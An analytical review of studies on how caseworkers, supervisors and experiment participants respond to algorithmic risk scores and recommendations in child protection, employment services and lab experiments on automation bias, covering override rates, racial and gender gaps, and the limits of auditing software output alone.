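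Grimon and Mills report that the Colorado model scores 0.76 on a standard measure of accuracy. If we pick one child whom the authorities later removed from home and one whom they didn't, the model gives the first child the higher risk 76% of the time. This is useful information about risk, but a team can't use it to work out where a visit would do the most good.

Grimon and Mills did not measure how much each child would benefit, so this explanation is still a hypothesis. The results for children with a score of 20 fit it fairly well. Among those whom teams chose not to investigate, the index of harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average without the tool, but only about 0.1 above average with it. The teams still declined to investigate many high-scoring children, but they seem to have become better at choosing which ones. Requiring teams to investigate all such children might have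 helped before the tool arrived, but would probably have achieved little afterwards.

### More foster placements in Northampton County

In another trial, officials responded to the scores much more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Foster placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others.

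| | Colorado | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length of the trial | 4,681 children, 17 months | 4,752 child referrals, 14 months |
| Who saw the score | Teams of about five social workers | Supervisors |
| What they decided | Whether to investigate a new report | Which cases needed closer scrutiny |
| Response to the highest scores | No more investigations than before | More foster placements and services |
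| Later outcome | Fewer hospital admissions for injuries | Fewer new reports of maltreatment |

The difference may arise because people saw the score at different stages of a case. A team that screens new reports decides whether an allegation justifies a visit, and the Colorado score contained no information about the allegation. When officials consider services or a placement, the family's history probably bears more directly on the choice. If the Northampton score predicts removal, as the scores in Colorado and Allegheny do, it also comes close to forecasting one of the officials' next decisions.

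Practical limits may matter too. The Colorado teams had fairly fixed capacity, so investigating more high-scoring children would have meant dropping others whose current allegations looked more serious. A supervisor can respond to a score in smaller ways, such as rereading a file or asking more questions. The Colorado teams also had to decide unanimously, which may have made it harder for a score alone to settle a case. But the two trials differ in all these ways, as well as in place and staff, so we can't tell which difference was responsible.

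It is also harder to say whether the response in Northampton was an improvement. Removing a child from home is drastic, and a high risk does not by itself show that the child will be better off in foster care. The fall in new reports is encouraging, but some of it could have occurred because more children were no longer living with the adults whom people had reported. In Colorado, new reports didn't change detectably even though injuries apparently fell, so the number of reports may be a poor measure of harm.

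A tool that influences placements can also appear more accurate as a result. Suppose it predicts removal, and officials remove more high-scoring children because of their scores. A later audit would find a closer match between scores and removals, even if the tool had become no better at identifying children in danger. To interpret the match, the auditor would need to know how much the scores had influenced the decisions.

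### What caseworkers said when the score appeared

Decision records can't show what people thought of a score, or whether they had made up their minds before they saw it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examined both questions using transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only teams chosen at random could see a score. Unlike the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial, these teams were supposed to discuss the report and reach an initial view before looking at the score.

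The caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." Another called such scores "useless". The tool also displayed the share of children at each score whom the authorities later removed. That share was below 5% for scores under 9 and only 35% for a score of 20, so a middling score indicated that removal was unlikely. But caseworkers discussed only the number from 1 to 20. Grimon and Mills noticed the same habit in their county, where a score of 15 sounded alarming but corresponded to a 14% chance of removal.

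Teams looked more closely at very high and very low scores, especially when the scores confirmed what they already thought. After deciding not to investigate a case, caseworkers said a low score "makes sense" and moved on. Such a case would appear in the county's records as agreement with the score, although the score had no visible influence on the decision.

When the score contradicted them, caseworkers usually found a reason to discount it. One said of a surprising score that "it doesn't really actually change my mind necessarily". Others argued that the tool gave too much weight to old events and to particular risk factors such as alcohol, or that it did not account for the current situation. Some of these objections were sound. The model left out the new allegation, so it could not take account of a recent injury or a parent who had just stopped taking medication. Other objections were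 mistaken. Some caseworkers assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model didn't use parents' criminal records.

Records would show all these cases as overrides, without separating good reasons from mistaken beliefs about the software. An agency that wanted to reduce bad overrides would need to know the reasons, because training might correct a false belief about the inputs but would not supply the missing information about the allegation.

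Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an ambiguous report of physical abuse, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a caseworker said after seeing a score of 20 that they didn't "feel comfortable" leaving an allegation of sexual abuse alone, and the team asked colleagues to add it to an open investigation.

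Two is probably an underestimate of the score's influence. A caseworker may become more cautious without saying so, or anticipate the score while the team is still talking. Staff also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, which they take to confirm that scores seldom changed minds. This is weak support because the Colorado trial also found little association, yet children's outcomes apparently improved.

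The transcripts come from a larger randomised trial in Douglas County. Eiermann and colleagues report that caseworkers who had the tool were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports but treated low-risk ones no differently. In the transcripts, both decisions that changed also moved towards more intervention after a high score.

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical limitation meant that teams could see risk scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared decisions in the two sessions using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the tool, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often assigned the remaining ones to a less intrusive type of assessment. They did not treat high-risk reports differently. Cases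 were not randomly assigned to sessions, so morning and afternoon cases may have differed in other ways. The effects also faded after the first months, which suggests that a tool's early effects may not last.

### Racial gaps before the score, with it and without the workers

An audit of the Allegheny scores would have given good reason to expect a wider racial gap in investigations. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen those with the highest displayed scores. The table shows the results of their 2022 analysis.

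| Share of reports investigated | At least one Black child | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The gap was smaller in the workers' decisions than in the recommendations, where it was 15 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of selective adherence, in which workers would follow scores more readily for one racial group than for another. They attribute the smaller gap to the other information workers considered. The smaller gap doesn't mean the workers were fair. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that before the county adopted the tool, it was about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child with the same potential for future maltreatment.

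Rittenhouse and colleagues also view the tool's effect more favourably. They estimate that it reduced the 11-point gap in investigations between Black and White children by 3.3 points, and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points, or nearly half. Most of the change came from high-risk reports, which the county investigated by default, so a uniform rule may have left workers less room to treat similar families differently.

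The two studies may disagree less than they appear to. Rittenhouse and colleagues used data from 2010 to 2020, while De-Arteaga and colleagues had only 2015 to 2017, which included the period of faulty scores. A three-point change would be hard to distinguish from chance in the shorter period. The comparison groups also differ, since the earlier study compared reports about Black children with all others. The longer study probably gives the better estimate of the tool's effect on racial gaps, but it compares periods before and after the tool was introduced, so its result could reflect another change in the county that affected Black and White families differently. For removals, the researchers partly addressed this by comparing against reports that the county had to investigate anyway. Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, also lead a research programme on such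 tools, and Vaithianathan helped develop the one in Colorado.

The Colorado trial used random assignment but included only 170 Black children. Without the score, teams were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average predicted risk than other children with similarly low risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. Such a large change is hard to trust because some of the groups compared may have contained as few as 23 children. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score at least halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income, but these reductions were not statistically significant. Earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant combined result, which they later traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

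In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. Together, the studies offer little evidence that showing workers these scores makes racial gaps much worse. They are less informative about whether the scores reduce them, except perhaps in Allegheny.

Grimon and Mills also asked whether children in Colorado would have been safer if the score had made the decisions alone. They considered a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. As in Dane County, the outcome is on record where the workers and the rule would have made the same choice, but it has to be assumed where they would have differed. For children whom only the workers investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed, in the rule's favour, that they would have been no worse off without a visit. For children whom only the rule would have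 investigated, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

Even with this generous assumption, the rule did no better than the workers who had the score, unless a visit had an implausibly large effect. The workers' results were slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's claim that people and software together would outperform automation is therefore better supported on fairness than on safety. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did without the score, with no sign that these extra investigations would have reduced harm more.

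Rittenhouse and colleagues call a similar comparison in Allegheny "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to decide without a person. That is a fair reason not to treat the results as a forecast of what the county would do. But an auditor who examines only the scores and reports their racial gap as the tool's effect on families is also assuming that the tool decides alone.

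## Employment offices in Sweden and Switzerland

Employment offices face the same problem as child-protection agencies when they decide whom to support, because predicting who is at risk doesn't identify who would benefit from help. Many offices use profiling software to predict how long a newly registered jobseeker will be unemployed, or how likely he is to find work by a certain date. A caseworker then decides whether to offer help such as coaching or training. About a third of the countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had adopted such software by 2019.

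### High agreement and little visible influence in Sweden

Since 2020, Sweden's Public Employment Service has used software that estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months. According to *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025), the software uses 26 pieces of information, including age, education, past unemployment and the unemployment rate in the jobseeker's postcode area. If the resulting score is above a cut-off, the software recommends that the jobseeker search for work independently. Otherwise, it recommends a programme, either job search assistance from a private company or more intensive support such as vocational training. The caseworker sees the recommendation but not the score, talks to the jobseeker in a remote meeting and then decides.

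Rambjer studied about 130,000 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. The caseworkers followed 86.5% of the software's recommendations and overrode the rest. But the software recommended independent search in nine cases out of ten, and caseworkers treated that recommendation very differently from its other recommendation.

| Software recommended | Caseworker chose independent search | Caseworker chose a programme | Override rate |
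|---|---|---|---|
| Independent search | 107,865 | 10,953 | 9% |
| A programme | 6,832 | 5,713 | 54% |

Caseworkers' decisions would have matched about 80% of the recommendations even if the two had been unrelated. Two thirds of the people caseworkers put in a programme were people the software would have left to look for work alone. An auditor with only the recommendations would have known roughly how large the programmes were, but would have been wrong about most of the people in them.

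The recommendation also seems to have had no influence in borderline cases. The software's recommendation changes abruptly at the cut-off, but the share of jobseekers whom caseworkers left to search alone changed smoothly there. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges' release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the equivalent cut-off. The Swedish caseworkers may have followed the software when someone's score was far from the cut-off, but the result makes it hard to read 86.5% agreement as a sign that they deferred to it.

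These figures depend on how Rambjer reconstructed the decisions, because the agency's records have no single entry for them. She inferred many of them from whether the jobseeker started a programme within three months. If a caseworker sent someone to a training course but the person found a job before it began, the case could count as an override. The override rate was nearly 74% for intensive support, where she had to rely on programme starts, and 40% for job search assistance, where caseworkers had to record their overrides. The true override rate for programmes as a whole may be lower than 54%.

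### A gap that shrank and a gap that reversed

An output audit would have found that the software recommended programmes to immigrants more than twice as often as to natives, but the caseworkers' decisions showed a quite different pattern. Rambjer estimates that most of the gap in recommendations remains after adjusting for each group's average chance of finding work.

| | Software recommended a programme | Caseworker chose a programme |
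|---|---|---|
| Natives | 6.6% | 12.7% |
| Immigrants | 16.1% | 15.3% |
| Women | 9.7% | 12.3% |
| Men | 8.4% | 14.3% |

Caseworkers reduced the gap between immigrants and natives from 9.5 points to 2.6, almost entirely by putting more natives in programmes. They also reversed the gap between women and men. An auditor who reported the gaps in the software's recommendations as differences in access to support would have greatly overstated the gap between immigrants and natives and got the direction of the gap between women and men wrong.

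More equal access did not clearly benefit anyone. Natives were less likely to find full-time work within six months if their caseworker overrode more recommendations. Rambjer found no such effect for immigrants, but that estimate is too imprecise to show that the effect differed between the two groups.

### What caseworkers wrote when they overrode a recommendation

Caseworkers had to give a reason if they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance. Rambjer read and classified the 3,161 reasons they recorded, mostly in their own words. The table covers the main reasons for letting someone search independently. It compares the share of these people who found full-time work within six months with 55.6%, the estimated average if all jobseekers searched alone.

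| Recorded reason | Cases | Employment compared with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Already has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Has a high chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Sits on the board of a company | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Already gets help from an organisation funded by employers and unions | 295 | −16.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

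Nearly three quarters of these overrides concern a job, a board seat or help from elsewhere, any of which can make someone ineligible for a programme. In such cases, the caseworker could accept the software's prediction and still override its recommendation. Caseworkers dispute the prediction itself in only about a fifth of the overrides. An auditor who counted every override as a disagreement about someone's prospects would misunderstand most of them.

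The 502 people whom caseworkers described as likely to find work did better than average, so caseworkers seem to have had some ability to recognise them. The comparison is rough, because most people whom the software recommended for job search assistance had been unemployed for at least six months. The reasons also point to a possible problem, because caseworkers let 195 people decline a programme when they could have insisted on it and referred a refusal to a unit that imposes penalties. Fewer than a quarter of those 195 people found full-time work.

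Recorded reasons are better evidence than an override rate alone, but a caseworker writes them for her employer and may choose one that nobody will question. The Swedish records also contain no reasons for the 10,953 decisions to put someone in a programme against the software's recommendation, or for any decision to agree with it.

### Helping those most at risk or those who gain most

Jobseekers book a time slot without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so the assignment is close to random. This let Rambjer compare caseworkers with the software by the method Angelova and colleagues used for bail judges. She measured the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. A higher share means the caseworker reserved programmes for people less likely to find work by themselves.

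By this measure, caseworkers did 1.3 points worse than the software, but about half a point better than choosing at random. Only 20% of them beat the software. As with the judges, the result depends on extrapolation, and without it the range of possible answers is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

But this comparison assumes that programmes should go to the people at highest risk, and the Swedish government has also asked the agency to raise employment overall. Fredriksson and Rambjer, in *Prediction versus discretion*, point out that the software targets only risk, while caseworkers may pursue either aim. Rambjer expresses the conflict as a formula. Let *y*₀ be a jobseeker's chance of finding work alone, *y*₁ the chance with a programme, and *α* the weight that the government gives to need, from 0 to 1. The value of giving this person a place is

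*α*(1 − *y*₀) + (1 − *α*)(*y*₁ − *y*₀)

The first part is the person's risk of staying unemployed, and the second is how much the programme would help them. As an example with invented chances, suppose two candidates are being considered for the one remaining place.

| | Finds work alone | Finds work with a programme | Risk | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 25% | 80% | 5 points |
| Erik | 40% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |

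The software would recommend the programme for Anna, because she is at higher risk. A caseworker who gives the place to Erik instead overrides two recommendations, but raises the chance that someone finds work by four times as much. With these figures, Anna should get the place if *α* is above about 43%, and otherwise Erik should. Whether the two overrides are good therefore depends on *α*, even if the software predicts risk perfectly. The two aims always lead to the same choice only if people with a better chance of finding work always gain less from a programme.

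So a high agreement rate shows that caseworkers used the software well only if the government cares solely about risk, or if risk and gain happen to coincide. Rambjer found that jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker with a high override rate were less likely to be in full-time work six months later. This is the opposite of what one would expect if caseworkers had been overriding the software to help people like Erik. Compared with never overriding, the average override rate corresponds to a fall of 1.4 percentage points in full-time employment. After 12 months the estimated fall was about half as large and could easily be zero, although earnings over the whole year were still about 3% lower.

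People in a programme often have less time to apply for jobs, which could explain an early fall in employment. But most of the effect came from which people caseworkers chose for programmes, not from how many. Caseworkers appear either to have misjudged who would benefit or to have had other reasons for their choices, such as the jobseeker's wishes. Some programmes may also take longer than a year to help participants find work, which these data can't show. Rambjer has since defended the study as part of her doctoral thesis, and Uppsala University's summary, *Lovisa Rambjer defended her doctoral thesis on 1 June* (2026), repeats the conclusion that overrides made targeting less accurate and lowered employment.

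### Asking caseworkers in Fribourg what they believed

An experiment in the Swiss canton of Fribourg measured what caseworkers did and also what they thought of a jobseeker's chances, which the Swedish data do not show. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed 3,183 people who registered as unemployed between October 2013 and February 2014, and the 86 caseworkers who advised them.

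The canton wanted caseworkers to notice people at risk of long unemployment and support them early. After the first meeting with a jobseeker, the caseworker answered questions about the jobseeker's motivation, self-confidence and job search, and estimated how many days the jobseeker would be unemployed. The software combined the answers with administrative data to make its own prediction. It then showed each caseworker the predictions for a randomly chosen half of their clients on a coloured "barometer". About three months later, caseworkers gave a new estimate.

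The predictions changed beliefs only modestly. When the software predicted 90 days or fewer, caseworkers who saw the prediction lowered their estimate by about 24 days more than they did for similar clients whose prediction they had not seen, though this figure is imprecise. When it predicted more than 180 days, the difference was about three days. Caseworkers made their second estimate late, after seeing how the search for work was going, which could have hidden an earlier effect of the prediction. Both the first and second estimates exist for only 37% of the jobseekers.

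Caseworkers' actions changed too, but contrary to the canton's aims. Clients predicted to be unemployed for a short time became about six percentage points more likely to have a second meeting within 30 days, although official guidelines at the time called for fewer meetings with people who were easy to employ. Clients predicted to be unemployed for a long time, whom the canton most wanted to help, got no more early meetings than before. Caseworkers did not clearly change how often they assigned programmes or imposed penalties, or how many applications they required. Across all clients, the share with an early second meeting rose by less than one percentage point, so a comparison of averages would not have shown the shift.

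Arni and Körtner's estimates fit poorly with the assumption that predictions change decisions by changing beliefs when clients are grouped by what the caseworker had expected beforehand.

| Caseworker's first estimate | Software's prediction | Effect on her later estimate | Effect on the chance of an early second meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days or fewer | 90 days or fewer | 14 days shorter | +13 points |
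| 91 to 180 days | 90 days or fewer | 26 days shorter | none |
| 90 days or fewer | More than 180 days | 5 days longer | −4 points |

Caseworkers' beliefs changed most in the second row, where the software's prediction contradicted theirs, but the number of early meetings stayed the same. Meetings increased most in the first row, where the prediction roughly matched what the caseworker already thought. The groups are small, so the individual figures are unreliable. Nobody asked caseworkers how certain they were, so a matching prediction may also have made them more certain without changing their estimates much. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to treat a changed belief as evidence of a changed decision, or the reverse.

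Arni and Körtner suggest that the predictions changed whom caseworkers could be blamed for. Swiss employment offices are partly judged on how quickly people find work, and supervisors often discuss results with caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker can say that a client who stays unemployed was a difficult case. If the software had predicted 75 days, that excuse is less convincing. In a simple version of their model, a caseworker who expects a client to be unemployed for *b* days needs to shorten this by a fraction

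1 − *p*/*b*

to match a shorter prediction of *p* days. If she expects 90 days and the software predicts 75, she needs to cut the time by about 17%, which an extra meeting might achieve. If she expects 200 days, she would have to cut it by more than 60% and may not try. If the prediction is longer than her own estimate, there is no pressure at all. This would explain why meetings increased most when both expected a short spell.

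Predictions may have exposed caseworkers in Fribourg to blame, whereas Albright argued that recommendations protected judges in Kentucky from it. The evidence from Fribourg is indirect, because the study did not observe whether supervisors compared results with predictions. However, when caseworkers had no prediction, they did not arrange more early meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, which weakens the rival explanation that they simply prefer easy clients.

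The extra meetings may have helped clients who were predicted to be unemployed only briefly, the group the software rated least in need of support. These clients became about seven percentage points more likely to leave unemployment for a job within three months, with no sign of lower earnings later.

The software was also a poor guide to who needed support. Its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' first estimates explained 3.3%, so closer agreement with the software would not have been an improvement. It had performed much better in tests on the data used to build it. The predictions still changed whom caseworkers met. An audit of the software's performance in Fribourg would have found that it predicted poorly, but might have led the auditor to expect it to have little effect.

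### Few overrides in Poland

Caseworkers can also avoid software without overriding it. In Fribourg, many at first refused to fill in the questionnaire the software needed, because it took time and repeated information they had already recorded. Participation rose only after supervisors made it almost compulsory. Rambjer mentions an earlier Swiss trial, by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, in which caseworkers followed a tool's recommendations so rarely that the researchers found no significant effect on employment.

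In Poland, by contrast, officials reportedly changed very few of the profiles that software assigned to unemployed people. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on technology and rights, Polish job centres used the software from 2014 to 2019. An official interviewed each person at a computer, and the software scored the answers from 0 to 8 and assigned one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change someone's profile.

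AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. General satisfaction with the system is therefore unlikely to explain why officials changed so few profiles. This doesn't prove that they disagreed with particular profiles, since someone can dislike a system and still accept most of its results.

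The effort of overriding is a more plausible explanation, since the rules made it difficult to change a profile. A busy official might correct a serious mistake but let a doubtful case pass. She might also worry about how her manager would view a large number of changes. In both situations the agency's records would show agreement, although the official believed the profile was wrong. Secrecy may also have made it harder for an official to show that a profile was mistaken. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, write that unknown experts designed the algorithm and that its operating rules were secret.

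*When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study officials' reluctance to override software. Officials were critical of the software but hesitated to override it, partly because of policy and how their offices were organised. They also worked around it without openly correcting it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professional norms and the technology itself as causes. These findings count against the idea that people follow software mainly because they trust it too much. Training officials to be more sceptical would achieve little if they were already sceptical and lacked the time or authority to act on their doubts.

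Workarounds make a low override rate even harder to interpret. An official who has learned which answers lead to which profile can record the ones that produce the profile she wants, and the profile then matches her decision only because she determined it. The Swedish system also allowed caseworkers to correct a jobseeker's information and run the software again, and about 5% of the first profilings that caseworkers ran in meetings changed the recommendation. Many of these corrections were probably justified, but a count of overrides would not include them.

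Comparing overrides that take different amounts of effort can help show whether paperwork explains a low override rate. Sweden's 2022 rules roughly allow this comparison. If the software recommended independent search, a caseworker could choose intensive support freely but needed a committee's approval to choose job search assistance. Rambjer's data contain 10,953 overrides to intensive support and none to job search assistance. The approval rule is the obvious explanation, though the two kinds of help also suit different people.

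In April 2023 the Swedish agency dropped the approval rule and let caseworkers override any recommendation. It also introduced more accurate software that month, so comparing override rates before and after could not separate the effect of less paperwork from the effect of better recommendations.

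## Experiments on when people follow a recommendation

Agency records rarely show why an official agreed with the software. Experiments can help because researchers control both the recommendation and the evidence against it, and can show different people cases that are otherwise identical. But most experiments use invented cases, so the decisions don't affect anyone's job or freedom.

### Three teachers and two jobs

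Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked 2,854 people in the Netherlands to imagine that they sat on the board of a school that could keep only two of three teachers after a trial year. For each teacher, participants saw a short evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. The scores were 4, 6 and 8. One evaluation was positive, one mixed and one negative, but the teacher with a 4 never had the negative one. Following the score therefore meant dismissing a teacher whom the personnel officer rated above at least one colleague.

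Participants were randomly assigned to read that the score came from a machine-learning algorithm or from a team of consultants. Both groups read that it was 95% accurate. The comparison is useful because people may defer to any expert's number, in which case replacing the software with a human adviser would change little.

The first two experiments used members of the public, who can serve on Dutch school boards. The third used 1,345 civil servants.

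| Teacher dismissed | Public, algorithm's score | Public, consultants' score | Civil servants, algorithm's score | Civil servants, consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 11.1% | 10.5% | 4.8% | 8.6% |
| Worst evaluation | 79.9% | 82.3% | 89.1% | 83.9% |
| The third teacher | 9.0% | 7.2% | 6.0% | 7.5% |

Members of the public followed the algorithm about as often as the consultants, and civil servants followed it less often. Even the 11% may overstate the score's effect, because almost as many people dismissed the third teacher, who had neither the lowest score nor the worst evaluation. Some of those who appeared to follow the score may have chosen carelessly or for reasons of their own.

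Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report no automation bias. They tested only whether people follow an algorithm more than a human expert, which is narrower than the usual definition. It is also unclear whether following the score was a mistake. If a score is 95% accurate, ignoring it nine times out of ten could be algorithm aversion. Because the teachers were invented, none of them was truly the weakest, so the experiment shows how people weigh a number against a written report but not whether they weigh them well.

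### A Moroccan surname, and a scandal

The second experiment also tested for selective adherence. For about half of the participants, the teacher with the lowest score had the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. For the rest, she had a typically Dutch surname. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed the low-scoring teacher if she had the Moroccan surname and 8.6% if she had the Dutch one.

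This evidence is weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (*p* = 0.042), which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone, and nearly all of the difference comes from people who thought consultants had produced the score.

| Source of the score | Low-scoring teacher dismissed, Dutch surname | Low-scoring teacher dismissed, Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|
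| Algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Consultants | 6.2% | 12.9% |

The difference between the two rows could be due to chance, so we can't conclude that people are fairer when they use algorithms. But the experiment gives almost no direct evidence that people followed an algorithm selectively.

The design also can't rule out ordinary discrimination. Only the teacher with the lowest score ever had the Moroccan surname, so some participants may have wanted to dismiss her whatever her score, and could have done so without any software. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have had to give the surname to a high-scoring teacher in some cases, or show some participants no scores.

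Civil servants did the opposite, dismissing the low-scoring teacher less often if she had the Moroccan surname (5.0%) than if she had a Dutch one (8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this mainly to the childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to select benefit claims for manual checks, and nationality was one of the criteria. Officials wrongly accused families, many with dual nationality, of fraud and demanded repayments of up to tens of thousands of euros. According to a newspaper report that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc quote, the data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. An audit of the algorithm's output could have detected discrimination only in the automated selection.

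The government resigned over the scandal in mid-January 2021, and the survey of civil servants began on 2 February. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of how public bodies use algorithms. Among the 498 participants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, which is not a significant difference. This fits the explanation, but so few people followed either source that a real difference could easily go undetected in a group of 498.

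Civil servants may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced in a survey run by a panel with links to the government. The researchers find this less plausible than a genuine reaction to the scandal. They had not surveyed civil servants before the scandal, so they can't tell whether civil servants were reacting to it or already differed from the public.

### Following the AI when nothing contradicts it

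In the résumé experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants made the choice the AI favoured up to 90% of the time, compared with 11% in the Dutch experiment. This may be because the Dutch participants had a written report that contradicted the score, while Wilson's participants had almost nothing to weigh against the AI's recommendation.

Participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Two white men and two men from one other racial group were about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the AI never recommended him. Anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often participants chose both white candidates, including when the AI's preference was most extreme.

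| AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no AI) | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Both white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both other candidates | 9% | 14% |

The rates of 90% and 11% probably depended more on how much evidence against the recommendation the researchers included than on how trusting the participants were. An agency that wants to know how its staff will respond should first check how often their files contain evidence that could contradict the software.

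The same figures can be used to test for selective adherence. Participants followed the AI in about 90% of cases for high-status jobs and 85% for low-status ones, whether its recommendations matched stereotypes about who does the job or went against them. In this task, people seem to have favoured whichever group the AI favoured.

Participants' opinions of the AI did not reliably show how much it influenced them. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. An employer who asked staff whether they relied on the tool could therefore get honest but misleading answers. The analysis was exploratory, and participants who rated the AI differently may also have differed in other ways.

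Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before they saw the résumés. This appeared to produce about 13% more choices that went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also excluded 345 of 2,300 trials because participants had picked the unqualified candidate. The experiment can't show whether people would have followed the AI if it had recommended that candidate.

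### Friendly or hostile aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied whether claims about how well software has been tested affect how people use its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tail. Participants had a few seconds to answer, then saw a suggestion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the suggestion right or wrong at random. Some participants read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, and others that this was still in progress.

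Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested raised that rate by less than two percentage points.

Experience with AI mattered somewhat more, and people with a middling amount were the most likely to change their answers. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that complete novices distrust AI, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot are better judges of when to use it. But the estimates count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they show how much people relied on the AI but not whether they relied on it too much.

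The harder rounds provide some evidence on time pressure. They gave participants seven seconds instead of ten and hid more of the aircraft (a whole feature rather than a part). People changed their answers more often in these rounds, by about 3.5 points after advice from the AI and 4 points after advice from the analyst. The increase can't be attributed to the shorter time alone, because relying on an adviser also makes sense when one can see less. Seven seconds is also a poor model of the time pressure on a caseworker with too many files, who can decide which of them to read properly.

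In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, the estimated chance of following wrong advice from the AI was 8% for cadets and 18% for the comparison group, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the comparison group changed theirs about equally often for both.

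The researchers suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helps explain this, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses very little by taking advice. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice results, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The surveys also took place in 2022 and 2025, and people had much more contact with AI by the second.

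Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much weaker evidence of aversion than it seems. Four of the nine versions of each round included AI advice, so the public's 3,510 easier rounds should have included about 1,560 with advice. The analysis covers 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI only confirmed the participant's first answer. Participants who kept their answer in those rounds were following the advice, not rejecting it.

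The aircraft experiments support the main Dutch result. Neither the cadets nor the young people in the comparison group changed their answers significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. In the full sample of 9,000, people responded more to the human when the adviser was well tested, and more to the AI when the adviser was not. These results don't suggest that people generally defer more to machines than to other people.

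### Judging before seeing the advice

Agencies sometimes ask staff to form their own view before looking at a score, as the Douglas County child-protection teams were supposed to do. This should protect people from wrong advice but may also make them too reluctant to accept correct advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases.

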